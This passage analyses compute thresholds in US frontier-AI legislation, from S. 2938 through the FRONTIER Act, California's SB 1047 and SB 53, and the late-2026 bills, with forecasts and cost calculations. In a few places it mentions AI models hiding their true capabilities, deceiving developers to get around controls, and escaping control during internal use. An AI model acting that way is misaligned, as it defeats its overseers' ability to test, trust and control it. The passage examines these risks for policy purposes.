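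Epoch thinks this is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search. Neither GPT-5 nor xAI's Grok 4 fits well with the argument in Transformer that leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

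It is unclear whether the two OpenAI models exceed 10^26. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 from benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In the later comparison with GPT-5, it guessed that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, at around $500 million. A run that expensive was probably above the threshold. If the lower estimate is right, though, S. 2938 would not have covered the model that was OpenAI's flagship when the senators introduced the bill.

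Epoch expected this pattern to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training, two such increases would make them equal, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The threshold would then become informative again, if the law counts post-training. S. 2938 has no express rule on this, whereas the FRONTIER Act of 2026 counts later training.

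Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces training material for a smaller "student". The student gains some of the teacher's ability with less compute. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and the student 10^25, the student falls below the threshold when only its own training is counted. Epoch asks whether the student's total should include the compute that trained the teacher. Leaving it out can exempt capable students, but including it would cover every student of a large teacher, even a student small enough to run on a phone.

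### Rising budgets

These efficiency gains matter more because developers are still increasing their spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year. The $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a 10^26 run is 0.7% of that amount, although the quarterly figure includes much besides training.

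Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. The likely range for Claude Opus 4 extends down to 5 × 10^25. Several other models have no estimate. In a separate estimate, Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest training run it knows of.

Researchers expected the count to climb quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, began with the total compute available for AI and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions. Their median forecasts, with 90%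 intervals for the 10^26 line, were:

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Over 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

Epoch similarly forecast in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models. The mid-2025 list is too old to test either forecast for 2026.

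Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their intervals. This is a weak test because they had used the same years to set up the model. They also assume that developers will keep putting most training compute into their largest models. GPT-5 shows that a company with a growing budget may prefer a smaller training run and spend the rest on experiments or inference.

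If the forecasts are roughly right, the Energy Department would have about 17 new models to test in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments facing such growth could expand their capacity and reduce the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models. The EU's AI Office can adjust its own rules, whereas the Energy Secretary would need Congress to change those in S. 2938.

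Raising the threshold to 10^27 would help for only a year or two, as the table shows. A relative threshold would last longer. Kumar and Manning estimate that one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker similarly prefers a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year.

But a relative threshold makes the efficiency problem worse. Once somebody completes a run of more than 10^27 operations, the threshold no longer covers new models trained with 10^26, although they are no less capable than earlier models trained with that much compute and probably more so. If lawmakers want officials to examine the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as budgets grow and the largest runs get larger. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping with a bioweapon,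 it should fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability.

### Measuring capability instead

Lawmakers worried about a particular ability could have models tested for it instead of relying on a compute threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) partly supports this. It argues that a compute threshold shouldn't decide high-stakes questions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, because compute is an even poorer indicator of risk than capability is. But it also rejects the idea that one kind of threshold can replace the other. Heim and Koessler likewise call the debate over which is better "misguided", because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds.

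A capability test can't be run until there is a model to test, and it also requires an inference budget. A model might fail a weapons-related task when it answers immediately but succeed with 10,000 times more compute. Ord therefore wants evaluators to assume large inference budgets, but someone has to choose how large, and that number could go out of date just as 10^26 has. Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures, so that a model's status doesn't depend on any one of them.

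Testers also have to find abilities that a model may not reveal. S. 2938 includes "hiding its true capabilities" in its definition of scheming, so the programme would have to test for behaviour that could make its other results unreliable. A compute threshold avoids this problem because hiding abilities doesn't change how many operations the developer used to train the model.

S. 2938 contains most of what a combined system would need. Compute determines who enters the programme, and the department then tests what the models can do. But the bill does not tie developers' duties to the test results. A model stays in the programme even if it proves harmless, and it can be sold even if it proves dangerous, provided that its developer keeps participating.

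## 2026: compute combined with revenue and spending

Two House texts from the summer of 2026, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, combine the 10^26 threshold with tests of revenue or spending, which California legislators had tried first. The federal proposals of 2024 and 2025 had no tests based on the cost of a training run or the developer's revenue.

### Dollar tests in California

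Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

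At 2024 prices, the two tests set almost the same limit. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

A run that reached 10^26 operations would therefore already have passed the cost test. That changes as computing gets cheaper:

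| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

A model had to meet both tests, so the harder one to meet determined whether the law covered it. Once the price of compute fell below $1.44 an hour, the cost test would be the harder one. If prices start at $2 and halve every 2.1 years, the pace Heim and Koessler cite, they reach $1.44 in about a year. After that, each halving doubles the compute a developer can use without coming under the law.

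This protects small developers, because the law keeps applying only to expensive training runs. But it works against lawmakers who worry about a particular ability, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach it, and cheaper chips let a developer use more operations before the law imposes any duties.

SB 1047 would have let officials respond to such changes. According to the legislative database Legiplex, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models.

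Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and uses revenue instead of training cost. Legislators added a $100 million revenue test that summer to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By September they had raised the threshold to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

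A revenue test doesn't change with the price of chips, but it measures the company rather than the model. It treats a firm with large advertising sales as large even if AI earns it nothing, and a laboratory funded by investors as small. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying the revenue test only to its heavier duties. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue still has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

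New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. All three states use broadly the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

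The draft then applies two tests based on the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A company with a frontier model counts as a "frontier developer" only if that revenue exceeded $50 million, and as a "large frontier developer" if it exceeded $500 million.

Frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire a government-licensed auditor, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Neither the draft's definitions nor the summary gives a reason for choosing 10^26.

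The $50 million test was new. FPF notes that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. Under the draft, a company with a frontier model but no sales would not be a frontier developer, so it would not have to report the theft of its model.

Such a company can be very well funded. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product on sale.

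The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A laboratory without revenue could therefore be freed from its lighter duties under California's law without taking on any federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", a broader complaint than the one about revenue.

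### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan and four other members. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the draft's definition of a frontier model but drops the $50 million revenue test for the lowest tier. Its higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

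| Tier | Tests | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk-management framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register and pay a fee; report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use |
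| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The independent verification organisation must judge whether that framework, and the company's safeguards generally, are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of the model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

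The spending test covers money for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. This is much broader than SB 1047's test, which counted only computing costs for one model. A company with many small experiments and one moderately large run could reach $1 billion. The list doesn't include the cost of running models for customers, so that spending may not count.

Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said not every developer should face the same regulation. These statements explain why the bill has tiers, but not why the compute threshold is 10^26 or why the spending tests start at $1 billion and $10 billion.

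The copy of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Lori Trahan's website appears to print the threshold as "10✖26". Read literally, that is 260 operations, which even a tiny model would exceed. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the threshold as 10²⁶, which must be the intended meaning.

### Counting later training

The bill counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. S. 2938 left unclear whether training after the original run counted.

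Counting later training matters more as developers spend more on it, but a model can then cross the threshold long after its release. A model that starts at 9 × 10^25 and gets an update of 3 × 10^24 every quarter would cross it with the fourth update. The developer would have to keep a running total, the burden Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid by counting only pre-training.

The rule is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on medical records. If the original run counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up has trained a frontier model and has the lowest tier's duties. The bill could also mean that each developer counts only its own operations, but it doesn't say so.

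The $50 million revenue test in the June draft would have exempted most such start-ups. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

### A laboratory with no revenue

A hypothetical laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, has no revenue, and has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that training run cost about $417 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. The laboratory would have only the lighter duties under SB 53 and no duties under the June draft.

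The FRONTIER Act would put the developer in the lowest tier. To count as a large developer, it would have to pass both a spending test and a revenue test, and it passes the first twice over but fails the second. It would not need a risk-management framework, an audit or a registration.

If the laboratory kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a report either, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to the model's weights, loss of control, and deception by the model to get around its developer's controls. But the Commerce Department might not know the laboratory had a frontier model until such an incident happened.

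If the laboratory earned $5 million a month from sales, its revenue would pass $50 million in the eleventh month. Its status would then change, and it would have 90 days to publish a framework. A laboratory funded only by investment could stay in the lowest tier indefinitely.

If it belonged to a larger company, the parent's revenue would presumably count, because the bill adds up the revenue of affiliates. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", so it is unclear whether a directly owned subsidiary qualifies.

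The revenue test seems to achieve little here. California legislators wanted to spare small start-ups, but a laboratory with $2 billion to spend can afford an audit. A laboratory without customers exposes fewer people to its models, but thieves could still steal the weights, and a model could still escape control during internal use. The bill treats both as critical safety incidents. Requiring either high revenue or high spending, instead of both, would bring this laboratory into the middle tier. But a retailer that fine-tuned a frontier model might then qualify on revenue alone, so spending alone may be the better test.

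### Thresholds that regulators can only raise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted.

This one-way power doesn't fit the bill's criteria for setting thresholds. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best includes the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and excludes the rest. The factors to consider include inflation, the cost of training, and advances in hardware and algorithms. Inflation and cheaper chips are reasons to raise a threshold, while better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

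At the pace MIRI estimated, after two years a model could be trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations to do what previously took 10^26. If officials found that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should be lowered under the criteria, but the Under Secretary would have to leave it at 10^26.

The bill's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order up to 90 days. The power extends to all three tiers, but it too is limited to frontier models and models derived from them, so the Secretary could not use it against an equally dangerous model trained from scratch with 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

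Reasonable arguments support the restriction. Companies below the threshold would know that an official could not suddenly bring them under the law, and Congress would keep control over any expansion of federal power. Kumar and Manning also forecast that the number of models above 10^26 will grow quickly, so regulators may need a way to reduce their workload.

But they could do that without raising the compute threshold. Higher revenue and spending thresholds would reduce the number of companies that need audits and assessments, while every developer above 10^26 would still have to report incidents. Raising the compute threshold would exempt developers below the new one from the law entirely.

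An increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later decided this was a mistake, returning to 10^26 would be a decrease. Agencies can usually repeal their own regulations, but the bill doesn't specify whether that is allowed here. The lowest tier's duties are fairly light, so setting its threshold too low creates some paperwork for developers, while setting it too high can leave the government unaware of a dangerous model. This is a reason to let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it.

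### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 line

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The venture capitalist David Sacks objected that this was too low. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

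The cost of computing supports part of his argument. 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and $7 million at $1, which many start-ups could afford. A threshold of 10^25 would also cover many more models, as Epoch AI's counts show. But a bill could avoid burdening small companies by pairing a low compute threshold with a spending test, so that a start-up with one $14 million run would have few duties or none.

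Algorithmic progress is a reason to choose the lower number, since Epoch roughly estimates that pre-training with 10^25 operations now achieves what once took 10^26.

AI safety advocates objected instead mainly to how little the government could do once a model was covered. Shakeel Hashim notes in the Transformer commentary *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) that the draft requires outside evaluators but sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. The draft would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act but give officials less power over them. The Commerce Department would need a court order to stop a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act directly. Hashim also calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

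An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. His reply, as Hashim reports it, did not address the compute threshold.

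### The bills of late 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the revised version.

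The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require models to meet federal safety standards. The definition of a covered model would matter more in both bills than in the original FRONTIER Act, where crossing 10^26 mainly triggers reporting requirements. If a licensing law used a compute threshold, a small difference in training compute could determine whether a developer needed permission to release a model.

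The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the act was "built to adapt as the technology changes". Their announcement did not define the frontier models the act would cover.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could restrict training compute as well as use it to decide which models to examine. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is an obvious input, so a limit might, for example, allow a company whose last model took 5 × 10^26 operations to use no more than 1.5 × 10^27 for the next.

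Such a limit would need the same counting rules as a threshold, and better algorithms would weaken it in the same way. A company could stay within its compute limit and still make a much more capable model, which may be why the draft also allows limits on capability growth. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the same center track capability trends, especially how well AI systems can develop new models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

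Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.
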